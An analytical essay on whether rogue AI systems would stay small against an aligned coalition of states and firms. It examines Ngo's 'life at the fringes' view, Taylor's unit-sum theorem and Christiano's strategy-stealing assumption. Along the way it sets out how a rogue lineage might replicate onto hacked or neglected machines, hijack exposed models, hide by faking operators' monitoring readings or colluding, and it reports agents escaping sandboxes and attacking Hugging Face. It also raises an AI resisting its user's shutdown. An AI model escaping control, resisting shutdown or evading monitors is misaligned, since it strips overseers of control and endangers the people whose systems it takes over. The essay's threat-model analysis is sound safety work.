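# Would aligned AI backed by states and firms keep rogue AI small? The argument from resources

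## What a rogue AI needs in order to run, copy itself and improve

A rogue AI is an AI system that runs without the permission or control of any person or organisation entitled to control it. Some AI safety researchers expect such systems, if they appear, to stay few and weak. They argue that states and large firms will have well-behaved AI systems working for them, and hold nearly all the computing power, the money and the legal standing to acquire more. Other researchers think this is too optimistic, because a rogue AI can steal what it cannot buy, has none of the disadvantages of staying obedient, and can copy itself, which would let it grow quickly from a very small start.

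If an AI model copied itself onto a few machines outside its developer's control and nobody had noticed yet, what would it need to still be running a week later, and who holds those things?

Nobody has reported a case that goes quite this far. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four kinds of event. AI systems have already broken out of the environments meant to contain them and broken into other people's computers, as when OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. The other two, full escape and the infiltration of an organisation from inside, remain hypothetical, though Sourbut thinks they may be near.

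A *rogue lineage* is an original rogue AI together with the copies and modified descendants it sets up. The lineage usually matters more than any one copy, since switching off a single machine achieves little if others keep running. The *incumbents* are the states and firms that now own or control most AI chips, data centres and capital. The *aligned coalition* is the set of states, firms and AI systems that oppose rogue AI and act on the intentions of their legitimate principals (the people or bodies with the right to direct them). The two groups overlap, but an incumbent may run AI systems that do not do what it intends, or may see little reason to help a competitor deal with a rogue AI. The assumption that the coalition acts together is therefore fairly demanding.

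An AI can also be rogue even if people can stop it. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel describes "loss of control" as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A rogue AI that a cloud company can find and delete within hours does not meet that description.

### What one running copy requires

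A copy needs the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough *compute* (processing capacity, mostly on specialised chips in data centres) can run the model. The weights of an *open-weight* model are easy to get because anyone may download them. A closed model's weights are much harder to get because they stay on the developer's servers while users reach the model over the internet. Palisade Research, a security lab, tested whether AI agents could hack a computer and set up a copy there. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the closed models in the test had no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen, an open-weight model, instead. A closed model could still get out with human help, if a thief or a careless employee put its weights on the open internet.

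The next requirement is chips with enough memory. Running a finished model is known as *inference*, and for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces, the chip has to read through a large part of the weights. To work at a useful speed, then, the weights must sit in the chip's own fast memory. The amount needed is simple to work out:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

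A parameter is one of the numbers in the weights. Each is commonly stored in two bytes, and compression can reduce this to about half a byte with some loss of quality. The table applies the formula to four model sizes and to a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, a common size. The figures are minimums, since a running model also needs working memory for the text it is processing.

| Parameters | Memory at two bytes each | Memory at half a byte each | 80 GB chips needed at two bytes |
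|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB | 1 |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| 122 billion | 244 GB | 61 GB | 4 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 25 |

The second row is the size of Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models in Palisade's test. The model runs on a single high-end graphics processor, according to *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF*, a Romanian news report from Antena 3. The last row stands in for a *frontier* model, one of the most capable that exist at a given time. Developers of closed frontier models mostly keep their sizes secret, so the trillion is only an illustration.

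The number of chips understates the gap between the two. When a model is too large for one chip, the chips that share it must pass intermediate results to one another for every token, and they need very fast links to do so. Twenty-five hacked computers in twenty-five cities could together store a trillion-parameter model, but they would run it very slowly. A frontier-sized copy therefore more or less has to run in a data centre, under a customer account, where there is an owner and someone checks the bills. A small model can run in many more places. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes tests at the AI developer Anthropic on household devices such as Android TV boxes, in which a model of 9 billion parameters got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman consider data-centre chips valuable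 to a self-copying model but not strictly necessary, and they expect a lineage without them to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days.

A single copy needs little electricity. One data-centre chip, with its share of the cooling and the rest of the server, draws about a kilowatt, or about 170 kilowatt-hours a week. Ten thousand such chips draw ten megawatts, which is hard to hide from a utility. Electricity therefore constrains a large lineage far more than a small one, unless the large one is spread across machines whose owners pay the bills without looking closely.

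The copy also needs a network connection, both to do anything useful and to move its weights to the next machine. At one gigabit per second, 54 GB takes a little over seven minutes to transfer and 2,000 GB takes about four and a half hours. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, thinks these transfers alone would expose most such attempts, because sending 100 GB through a company's network for every newly hacked host is very noticeable. The objection seems strong for well-monitored companies, but it is weaker for a home connection, where 54 GB is roughly an evening or two of high-resolution video. Zhou and Freeman point out that an open-weight model can also avoid part of the problem, because the new machine can download the weights from a public site instead of getting them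 from the old one.

Somebody has to pay for the chips. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour, one chip costs $336 a week and twenty-five cost $8,400. A rogue AI could pay with money it had earned or stolen, but it would also need an account under some name and a payment method that the cloud company accepts. It could instead take over a machine and leave the owner with the cost, or send its work to a model that someone else is already running.

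Criminals already use this last method. The security firm Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and captured the instructions of an attack agent that tried to run on it. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) quotes Symantec: "Running a model always costs someone money." By using a stranger's model, the operators shift that cost to the victim, stay anonymous and avoid the bans a provider would impose. The instructions allowed the agent up to 100,000 steps without human approval. People launched this agent for their own ends, so this was a crime committed with AI and not a case of rogue AI, but the method does not require a human operator. It also loosens the first requirement on the list, because an agent that borrows a running model needs no weights of its own, only its instructions, its stored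 notes and a supply of unguarded models. Such an agent is fragile, because it stops when the owner cuts off access, unless it has already found another model.

The copies in the opening case have very little besides their weights. The chips, power, network and payment system they use belong to other parties, mostly incumbents or their customers, and any of these owners can cut the copies off once it knows what is running. Much of the later argument depends on how often the owners would know and how quickly they would act.

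### Why improving costs more than running

*Training* produces a model or changes it. Under a widely used rule of thumb, training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, while inference takes about 2 × N operations for each token the model produces. Training the model once therefore takes about as much arithmetic as having it produce 3 × D tokens, three times as many as it was trained on.

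Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Training a model of 27 billion parameters on an assumed 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. One good data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 190 years to do this, and a thousand of them would need ten weeks. One such chip can run the finished model today. The estimate covers one successful training run and excludes failed attempts, experiments and data collection. Frontier models need far more computation than this small one.

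Training also takes more memory than running a model. A standard training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because it stores corrections and running averages as well as the weights. A model with 27 billion parameters then needs 432 GB, so even this model no longer fits on one chip. The chips must also exchange corrections continually during training. A lineage with a thousand chips in a thousand different places could therefore run a thousand copies of a small model and still have great difficulty training a better one.

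Other ways to improve take fewer resources. A lineage could adjust a small set of added weights, which for a small model fits on one or a few chips and can make it better at a particular job. It could write better software to give the model its tools, memory and working routine. It could also discard its weights and download a newer open-weight model that someone else has paid to train. It would then depend on what others choose to release, and the rogue AI would risk replacing itself with a model that may not share its aims. "Improve" can therefore mean anything from an afternoon's work on one chip to months on many thousands, and claims that a rogue lineage could or could not improve itself are hard to assess without knowing which kind of improvement the claimant means.

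### From yardstick to threat

Researchers call these abilities *autonomous replication and adaptation* (ARA). *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), a report from the evaluation organisation METR, defined ARA as the ability to acquire resources, create copies of oneself and adapt to new challenges outside the laboratory. METR mainly treated ARA as something to measure and tested AI agents on 12 related tasks, though its report also warned of wide-reaching consequences. By 2025 the emphasis had shifted towards the danger. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) treats ARA as a "threat model" and self-replication as an essential step by which an AI could form a fleet of agents and go out of control.

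A laboratory test can show whether a model can go from one copy to a few in favourable conditions, but not whether the copies would last for a year against cloud companies, police forces and defenders with better AI. A high score therefore rules out only one reason for thinking that rogue AI will stay small, which is that it cannot copy itself.

### Three outcomes and three quantities

Disputes about rogue AI often conflate three different outcomes. A lineage may *die out*, losing copies faster than it makes them until none is running. If the model is open-weight or leaked, someone can still restart it from files that survive on people's disks. A lineage may *persist as a small minority*, replacing copies about as fast as it loses them while holding a tiny part of the world's compute. Or it may *gain a large share*, enough to rank with a major state or AI company. A person can consistently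 believe that rogue AI will never be eliminated and that it will never hold 5% of the world's AI chips. Evidence that rogue copies are hard to remove supports the first belief but is very weak evidence against the second.

Size needs similar care. The *share* of resources that a lineage holds is one quantity and the *absolute amount* is another, and in a growing world they can move in opposite directions. Suppose that the world has 20 million AI chips and rogue systems run on 0.1 per cent of them, which is 20,000. If a year later the world has 50 million and the rogue share has dropped to 0.06 per cent, rogue systems run on 30,000. The share has fallen by two fifths and the amount has risen by half. (These figures are invented for the arithmetic.)

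The third quantity is the *amount needed to do serious harm*, which depends on the harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) grades AI risks by severity: local harms strike particular people or places, catastrophic harms affect about a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, and existential harms do not allow recovery. One competent copy on one chip might be enough to shut down a hospital's computers. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to disempower humanity, and the amount would change as better models got more out of each chip and as defences improved.

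The argument from resources concerns the share of resources a rogue AI would hold, and it supports a conclusion about safety only with a further premise about how much serious harm requires. If a rogue AI must win a contest against the aligned coalition to do serious harm, the amount it needs grows with the coalition, so a small share is reassuring however many chips it represents. But if some serious harms take only a fixed amount of resources, such as the compute to plan one successful attack that defenders cannot block, a rogue AI with a constant share of a growing total will eventually have enough.

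## The case that rogue AI stays small and starved

The idea that well-behaved AI systems would keep bad ones in check goes back at least to December 2015, when Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory that would share its work with everyone. The journalist Steven Levy asked them whether sharing it would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most humans are good and together they contain the few who are not, and he expected a great many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He feared a single system far more powerful than any other, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong. According to *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (2023), Musk told Levy that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

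The blogger Scott Alexander reprinted part of the interview that month in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) and disagreed with it. He accepted that the plan makes sense if AI improves slowly, since there would then be many AIs of about equal ability, and people could adjust them until they cooperated. But if one system jumped far ahead within weeks, he argued, it would have no rivals to restrain it, and perhaps no human would control it. He also thought a careless developer would outpace a careful one who stopped to test, and that open publication would let the careless developer start from the careful one's results. So the argument already depended in 2015 on no AI getting far ahead of the rest and on most AIs doing what their owners want.

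Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a different version of the argument in a January 2024 interview with TIME. Altman had relied mainly on numbers, whereas LeCun relied on good AIs being more capable. He wanted AI to be developed as openly as possible, so that progress would be fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". If somebody then built a badly behaved AI, by accident or on purpose, smarter good AIs would take it down, as police or armies would.

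LeCun's interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, and that open-source AI would take it away. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons although the police have a legal monopoly on force in most of the country. This answer is fairly weak because police forces can usually bring far more force than any private gun owner, and the dispute is about whether good AI would have the same advantage over bad AI. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, has also answered that a stronger defender can lose if attacking is easier than defending.

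LeCun has not become more worried since. When Forlini (2026) interviewed him after this summer's incidents for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he blamed the rogue agents on leaky sandboxes (the closed environments in which developers test AI), according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. If he is right, better engineering would fix the problem, and the incumbents can pay for it. But OpenAI was already one of the richest AI developers when its agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, which is some evidence that a firm can have ample resources and still not spend enough of them on containment.

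Altman and LeCun both wanted AI spread widely, and people who defend open-weight models still argue this way. *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports their claim that criminals will get such models regardless, while good people can use them for defence. Later versions of the argument rely much more on the claim that rogue AI will stay weak because a few firms hold the best models and the chips to run them. Wide release supports the earlier version but somewhat undermines the later ones, because every open release gives a rogue lineage a better model for free.

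### Life at the fringes

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, set out the most influential of these later versions in 2024. He was replying to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had argued that a model able to earn enough to pay for its own computing could persist on the internet like an endemic virus and evolve. Ngo thought that a rogue AI would have to operate at the fringes of human society and constantly fight off attempts to find it and shut it down. To stay relevant, it would also have to improve itself as fast as the leading laboratories improved their models, with far less compute.

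Growth would make a rogue AI easier to detect. A handful of copies may escape notice, but a lineage that spends millions of dollars on compute is in effect a large criminal organisation, and police, banks and cloud companies have many ways to detect one. Ngo thought it would be hard to stop a rogue AI from committing profitable crimes but relatively easy to stop it from spending the proceeds on chips. The second claim drew the most resistance from other participants in the exchange, who pointed out that buyers could get powerful chips in many places with minimal identity checks, and that a rogue AI could recruit people to buy them or set up a sham start-up.

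One of these critics argued that dozens or hundreds of separate cells of roughly human-level AIs might survive even a concerted effort to remove them. But the critic did not expect them to get 5% of the world's graphics processors, and thought the world could deny them access to most of the supply. The two sides therefore disagreed less about how large the rogue share would be than about whether anyone could remove the last copies.

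A more serious challenge to Ngo's argument was that rogue AI, even if far behind, could catch up if the laboratories slowed down or stopped. Ngo replied that a world able to pause AI development could also throttle rogue AI easily. He compared rogue AI to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China were racing to build something far worse than nuclear weapons. North Korea would fall further behind during the race, and the political will to end the race would be enough to deal with North Korea's programme too. His critics agreed only in part, because a government can question a laboratory's employees, but a rogue lineage may have none. One critic guessed that powerful rogue AIs might reduce the chance of a serious slowdown attempt working by about 20%.

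Ngo's claim covers only models of roughly human ability or slightly above. He accepted that superintelligences (systems far beyond human ability) could manage everything he had described and that the result would be terrible. He was more worried about AI that subverts key human institutions from inside than about rogue copies. He noted that while rogue copies struggled to survive, people would be deliberately deploying millions of other models, some possibly misaligned, on very sensitive work such as building the next generation of AI.

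Ngo therefore ranks rogue AI low partly because he ranks another danger higher, so his reply should not reassure anyone about AI risk as a whole. That danger could also weaken his argument, because many of the models searching for rogue copies would be among those same millions. If enough of them were disloyal, the rogue copies would face much less opposition than he supposes.

### Guarded chips and neglected machines

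By 2026, researchers had built a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, around small open-weight models released in 2025. The worm looked for weaknesses in each new machine and, after breaking in, checked its hardware. If the machine was powerful enough, the worm installed another copy of the model there. Otherwise, the new agent sent its queries back to the model on the machine it had come from. A forum post about the worm warned that this kind of self-copying AI had arrived. A reply on the same forum, written after the Hugging Face attack, argued that such agents would probably not threaten humanity's survival.

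The reply's main argument is that owners guard valuable compute. The data-centre chips that a frontier model needs are so profitable to rent out that an owner soon notices if they are idle or stolen. If a rogue AI openly took over a data centre, the operator could shut everything down and reset it, and would have good commercial reasons to do so. A rogue AI could instead hide, for instance by using 1% of a data centre and faking the readings its operators monitor. But staying hidden would keep it small, and defenders would still far outnumber its copies.

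Machines that nobody looks after are easier to take over, but most of them can run only small models. Small models keep getting more capable, though one commenter who broadly agreed with the reply thought they were improving more slowly than frontier models. So rogue AI could run weak models on neglected machines but would mostly be shut out of the machines that run strong ones. Even a frontier model that escaped with its weights would face millions of deployed copies of itself, many of them doing security work.

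Defenders with frontier models would then set the standard of security. One frontier model can attack a system repeatedly while another fixes each hole the first finds, and the reply's author thinks this would make the system immune to worms that run on weaker models. The author also expects that rogue agents will never hold more than 1% of the world's inference compute at one time or advance the frontier of model capability.

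Even 1% of inference compute could support many rogue copies. Suppose that half of the 20 million AI chips in the invented world used earlier are running inference. One per cent of those is 100,000 chips, enough to run 4,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 25 chips per copy. The author gives 1% as a ceiling and may expect far less, but a rogue population could stay below that ceiling and still be larger than most criminal organisations.

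Other people on the forum mostly disputed the claim about defenders. One wrote that attackers use stolen compute while defenders pay for theirs. A security professional whose clients often call during a break-in estimated that at least two in three companies could not hold out against a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks. This is one person's estimate, though it allows for the bias in that sample. They also said that simple tools already find the worst weaknesses in company networks, but IT departments rarely use them. The claim about defenders seems to be the weakest point in the argument, because frontier models can set the standard of security only on machines whose owners install the fixes, and many hospitals and public offices still run software that is decades old.

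The author accepted that the argument fails if the leading AI companies neglect their own security. Much of the compute they used for training in early 2026 was badly isolated, which the author called a bad sign but not fundamentally hard to fix. The argument also fails if governments stop those companies from deploying their best models, because rogue agents would then face weaker opponents. In the discussion, the author added that the argument mostly concerns models behind the frontier. A new model that took over its developer's data centres during training, and then most of the world's AI chips, would be a different kind of threat.

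### The cat-food company that tries a coup

Some economic versions of the argument do not require superior defenders. Suppose a rogue AI tries to fund itself by selling services online. People can run similar agents for profit, keep an off switch and reinvest what they earn. This competition lowers the price of the services and may raise the price of chips, so a rogue AI that pays for its compute would make little or no profit. It could avoid this problem by stealing, but it would then have to get past security.

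Another forum discussion extends the point from income to power with an analogy. A cat food company decides to stage a military coup so that it can own all the world's resources and make as much cat food as it likes. Its competitors keep testing new flavours and improving their advertising, and they take its customers. The police and the army, which specialise in stopping such attempts and start with far more resources, also intervene. On this view, a misaligned AI firm would be in the same position, because every other AI firm would compete against it and every AI-backed government would want to keep property secure.

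This version requires less of AI systems. The competing firms need not be loyal to humanity, as long as they prefer their own business to somebody else's coup. The argument would therefore still hold under some alignment failures that would defeat LeCun's version, which depends on AIs that are actually good.

The argument fails if the AIs collude. Cat-food companies have different owners who want different things, but competing AI firms may run copies of the same few models. If those copies secretly shared an aim, they might help the coup or do nothing to stop it. One proposed safeguard is to have AIs watch one another, rewarding those that report a plot and punishing those that do not. That could work while people can check the reports, but it becomes much harder if the AIs understand things that no human can verify.

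### What the view has to assume

These versions differ, but a confident forecast that rogue AI will stay small and do little harm needs roughly six premises.

1. **The gap is large.** The aligned coalition starts with far more compute, money and skilled labour than any rogue lineage, enough to absorb mistakes.
2. **Exclusion works.** Owners and sellers of good chips keep rogue AI off them, whether it tries to buy, rent or steal. They need not stop every theft, but their losses have to stay small.
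3. **The lag persists.** A lineage's best model stays well behind the frontier. Stolen weights or a strong open release could shorten the lag overnight, and a long pause at the leading laboratories could shorten it gradually.
4. **The alignment tax is modest.** This tax is whatever developers and their AI systems give up in speed, money or ability to stay aligned. If it is heavy, a rogue AI could get more out of each chip than its opponents do, and the gap in chips would overstate the gap in strength.
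5. **Resources translate into defence.** The coalition has to turn its advantage into repaired software and quick shutdowns, including on machines that it does not own. Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is a more formal attempt to say why holding most of the resources might be enough. Without this premise a rogue AI could stay small and still do great damage.
6. **The incumbents' own AI stays loyal.** All the other premises count the incumbents' AI systems on the coalition's side. If many of those systems changed sides together, the chips they run on would count for the rogue side, and a large gap in resources would then favour the rogue AI. The cat-food version can make do with AIs that are selfish, provided that they do not collude.

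## The strategy-stealing argument: why holding most resources might be enough

None of these six premises explains why a side that starts with most of the world's resources should still hold most of them later. Small companies sometimes overtake large ones, so a head start does not guarantee a lasting lead. The most careful explanation relies on symmetry. If a rogue AI has 1 per cent of the resources, the other side can be divided into 99 parts of the same size. Each part can follow a plan as good as the rogue AI's, so the rogue AI should do no better than any one of them.

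### The symmetry argument

In *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, Jessica Taylor proved a version of this for an abstract contest. Each of n players chooses an action and then receives a share of a prize. It is a *unit-sum game* because no share is negative and the shares add up to 1. The game is *symmetric* if the result depends on the players' actions and not on who they are, so two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. Players can form a *coalition* and choose their actions together, using a rule called a *policy* that may involve chance.

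Suppose that a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, and that it knows the other side's policy. Taylor's theorem is that the coalition can then get at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation, meaning on average over the random choices. For k = 100 the proof goes as follows:

1. The minority has 1 per cent of the players. The majority divides itself into 99 groups of the same size as the minority.
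2. Each group chooses its actions independently, using the minority's own policy.
3. There are now 100 equal groups that all behave in the same way. Because the game is symmetric, they all expect the same share.
4. The shares add up to 1, so each group expects 1 per cent. The minority gets its 1 per cent and the majority gets 99.

Taylor points out that the plan only requires each of the 99 groups to coordinate as well as the minority does, so the whole majority does not have to keep a secret. A plan that required that would be fragile, because a small group can usually spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

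The guarantee is weaker when the majority does not divide evenly. In one example, five players each choose red or blue. Those who choose the more popular colour pay a dollar each, and the others split the money. Suppose two allies choose one red and one blue. The other three do best by choosing two of one colour and one of the other, but they still lose 50 cents between them. Adding a dollar to each player's result and dividing by five turns this into a unit-sum game, in which three players out of five, or 60 per cent, get only half the prize. The shortfall almost disappears for very large majorities. A coalition with 98.5 per cent of the players can be sure of about 98.48 per cent of the prize.

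A minority has no such protection. Taylor describes another symmetric game in which the prize goes to whoever chooses the most popular action. A majority that secretly agrees on a randomly chosen action takes nearly everything, because outsiders can only guess which one it chose. A majority can therefore get more than its proportional share, though the theorem guarantees only a roughly proportional one.

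This game is very different from the real world. In the game, the prize has a fixed size, so nobody can destroy any of it, and the same action works equally well for everybody. An expected share of 99 per cent could also mean either 99 per cent of everything for certain or a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, which most people would find much less reassuring.

Taylor was most concerned about whether one firm could copy another's strategy. The best way to gather resources depends on where one starts, so a firm that owns a port cannot simply repeat the moves of a firm that owns a mine. It would have to copy how the other firm plans around its circumstances, and Taylor did not know how to work that out from the firm's behaviour.

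### Influence that can wait for a purpose

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano applied the theorem to a world in which humans control 99 per cent of resources and unaligned AI (AI that pursues aims people did not intend) controls 1 per cent. He hoped that at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources would then go, in expectation, to things humans like. This conclusion depends on what he called the *strategy-stealing assumption*. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence.

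In game theory, a player "steals" a strategy by using one that the opponent could have used. Christiano explained in the comments on his post that he expected an aligned AI to use whatever procedure its rival had used to find a good strategy, rather than watch the rival and repeat its moves. This avoids Taylor's requirement that the majority know the minority's policy, but the aligned AI must then be about as good as its rival at finding strategies.

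Influence is *flexible* if its owners can decide later what to use it for. Money and compute are flexible, unlike a factory that can make only paperclips. Flexibility matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible will probably begin by gathering money, chips and energy, and people can gather those too before they have decided what to do with them. If they had to agree on the purpose of civilisation first, the AI could get far ahead while they argued.

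Some resources are more useful for some goals than for others, and Taylor had already suggested how to deal with this in *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*. In her example, the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, nobody knows which, and each solar panel can absorb only one colour. An AI buying panels for an undecided user can copy the proportions that everyone else buys. If 60 per cent of their panels absorb green, it spends 60 per cent of the user's budget on green panels and the rest on blue. The user then produces the same fraction of the world's energy whichever colour the sun turns. Someone who guessed correctly would do better, but the user's share does not fall.

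Christiano thinks some strategies cannot be copied. A parliament with obscure rules, for example, might allow manoeuvres that help one set of values and have no equivalent for another. Other strategies are open to everyone but work better for the majority. Anyone can cooperate mainly with people who share their values, but this helps most when there are many such people. He concludes that the assumption is not really true, but is close enough that people can act as if it were and then study the exceptions.

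### How the assumption can fail

Christiano lists eleven possible exceptions. One concerns civilisations inside computer simulations, and he sees no obvious way for it to break the assumption. The rest fall into roughly four kinds, though some belong to more than one.

He considers AI alignment the most important. If developers can build clever AI but cannot make it serve people, then building clever AI is a good strategy for the AI's own goals and a poor one for anybody else's. How much a larger share of resources helps depends on how badly alignment goes. Suppose that people get a fraction e of the influence from each unit of resources that an unaligned AI would get from it, and that influence is simply proportional to effective resources. With 99 per cent of resources, the human share of influence is

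99e / (99e + 1)

At e = 0.5 the share is 98 per cent, at e = 0.1 it is 91 per cent, and at e = 0.01 it falls just below half. So a large majority can survive a heavy alignment tax as long as the tax is a one-time loss. The actual size of the tax needs separate evidence. The calculation also assumes that the incumbents' own AI stays loyal.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, wondered how the world would get to a 99 to 1 split. He mostly worried that people would fail to solve alignment and deploy the AI anyway, which he expected would give unaligned AI most of the resources. He accepted that the split could arise if people had mostly solved alignment, progress was gradual, and unaligned systems appeared through accident or malice. The argument that rogue AI stays small is about this second scenario.

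Humans also have needs that an AI lacks. They want to stay alive, so an AI that does not depend on them can threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems they rely on. They want to keep talking to one another, which exposes them to manipulation. If an AI acts on whatever its owner wants, an attacker can redirect it by changing the owner's mind. A larger share of resources pays for vaccines, shelters and filters, but humans remain vulnerable, and a plague does not become more expensive to make as their share grows. Christiano notes that machines are also vulnerable because they rely on complicated infrastructure.

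People also spend resources on things other than influence. In Christiano's example, an AI with 1 per cent of resources devotes all of them to influencing the future while humans devote only a tenth of theirs, so the AI ends up with about 10 per cent of the influence instead of 1. This is the e = 0.1 case again. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that the majority could partly take back by taxing savers. The advantage would be more serious if the AI kept reinvesting more than people did, since its share would then keep rising.

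Threats are harder to offset with resources. If 1 per cent of agents threatened to destroy the world unless they got half of it, the other 99 per cent, who hold different values, could not usefully make the same threat, because they would have far more to lose. A larger majority would have still more to lose, so extra resources help only if they can prevent the minority from carrying out the threat. Christiano had no strong view on how severe this problem is, but could imagine it being a big deal. In a comment, Lukas Finnveden traced such cases to the assumption in Taylor's game that the prize is fixed. The theorem does not apply if players can destroy part of the prize.

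A related worry is that reckless agents can take risks that careful ones avoid. Christiano thought this mattered less, because causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI alignment, replied that some people might want to kill everyone and might build AI to do it. Christiano agreed that anyone who wanted a barren universe would have an advantage.

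The remaining exceptions arise because some values are easier to pursue or spread than others. Several unaligned AIs with simple, explicit goals might agree on a compromise and form one very efficient coalition, while humans with vague goals failed to form 99 equally efficient ones. A larger majority can absorb some of this inefficiency, and Christiano thinks people could reduce it with lotteries, votes and rules for sharing gains. But if it is easier to convince people to "maximize the complexity of the universe" than to pursue something subtler, persuasion could erode even a large majority, because those who are convinced take their resources with them. Institutions with easily measured goals may have a similar advantage, and values also drift from one generation to the next, although Christiano worries less about both.

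### Wei Dai's objection

In the same comments, Dai's main objection was to how an aligned AI would find strategies at all. Many alignment proposals aim at *corrigible* AI, which lets its users correct it or shut it down. Christiano had described this kind of AI as serving a user's short-term preferences rather than working out and optimising for the user's ultimate goals. But users make mistakes and often fail to foresee which resources will matter in twenty years. Dai thought an AI that deferred to these mistakes would lose to one that planned freely for a distant goal. People also cannot copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand.

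Christiano answered that he meant broader preferences than wanting to start a car company, such as an instruction to make money and keep the user in control of it, or simply to acquire influence that the user could later use for any purpose. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower preferences, and suspected him of using the narrow sense to argue that the AI was safe and the broad sense to argue that it was competitive. Christiano replied that the narrow versions were components for use in training, and that the deployed AI would learn from an even smarter AI that knew as much as any unaligned one about which resources were worth having.

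Christiano also said that by "preferences" he meant what users would want on reflection. Dai saw a new problem with this, because an AI might resist its user's attempt to switch it off if it believed the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano acknowledged that designers might want to enforce corrigibility in every case, even against what people would prefer on reflection.

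The exchange ended without agreement. Christiano maintained that if a user expected other agents' resources to prove more useful, the user's AI would do better to gather the same kind. Dai replied that a person playing chess against a superhuman AI may know that it is getting the better position and still be unable to stop it, unless they let an AI of their own that plays to win choose every move.

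Dai seems right that people cannot match a superhuman planner without delegating the planning. They would then have to trust their AI on questions that no person could check, though this does not refute the strategy-stealing assumption. The objection is strongest for a long contest over the future of civilisation. It is weaker for a campaign to remove rogue copies from computers, where people can state the goal simply and count the machines that still run a copy.

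### Values that win because they consume

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked what would happen if technical alignment were solved completely. He separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard, for example, the guard's labour serves the parents' values. AI could likewise do all the work while human values directed it, so those values need not lose just because humans will be uncompetitive workers. But Carlsmith argues that some values may themselves be a handicap.

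His main example is a *locust-like* value system, in which the goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Two civilisations are racing to settle the galaxies, one with ordinary goals and one with locust-like ones. Suppose burning a whole galaxy would let a civilisation reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would keep the galaxy as raw material, but the locusts would burn it and so might get to everything first.

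Carlsmith distinguishes this from contests that leave everybody worse off, such as an arms race in which both sides would prefer smaller arsenals. Coordination can solve those because every side gains from a reliable agreement, but locusts like the race and have nothing to gain from stopping. Other agents could instead coordinate against them, by banning their creation or by limiting growth, reproduction and military power. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this coordination, but he finds it frightening because the power to stop every dangerous competitor could also support a totalitarian state, or one in which nothing new ever happens.

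The danger may be smaller than the example suggests. A civilisation with good values could also expand at nearly full speed and create happy lives later, which would give the locusts only a slight lead. Much then depends on whether settlers can defend a galaxy they have reached. One commenter on the talk thought it about 80 per cent likely that defence has the advantage in space, so that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith, who is less confident about space warfare, conceded to a questioner that he had been free to choose whichever rival values would do best against good ones, and that real competition may never produce them.

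Some of his other examples are closer to the dispute about rogue AI on Earth. Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal, and may spend time reflecting while less careful ones act. A rogue AI that steals chips could benefit from this even without locust-like values. But the aligned coalition would already own nearly everything on Earth, which makes restraining a rogue AI early far more practical than it would be between galaxies.

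### Which premises the argument supplies

Taylor's theorem shows that if both sides are equally effective and nobody can destroy the prize, a majority can expect to keep roughly its share. Anyone who applies it to rogue AI needs separate evidence that the aligned coalition starts with a large majority, that the alignment tax is modest and that the incumbents' AI is loyal.

The argument does not need some of the other premises from the resource case, such as exclusion. Even if a rogue AI could buy chips as freely as any company, its share would stay at about 1 per cent as long as everyone else bought and used chips equally well. This makes the argument useful to people who doubt that cloud companies could keep rogue AI off their machines. The argument also holds if the rogue AI is as capable as frontier systems. But it assumes that being small does not help the rogue AI grow faster, for example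 by letting it take easy targets that would make little difference to a large coalition.

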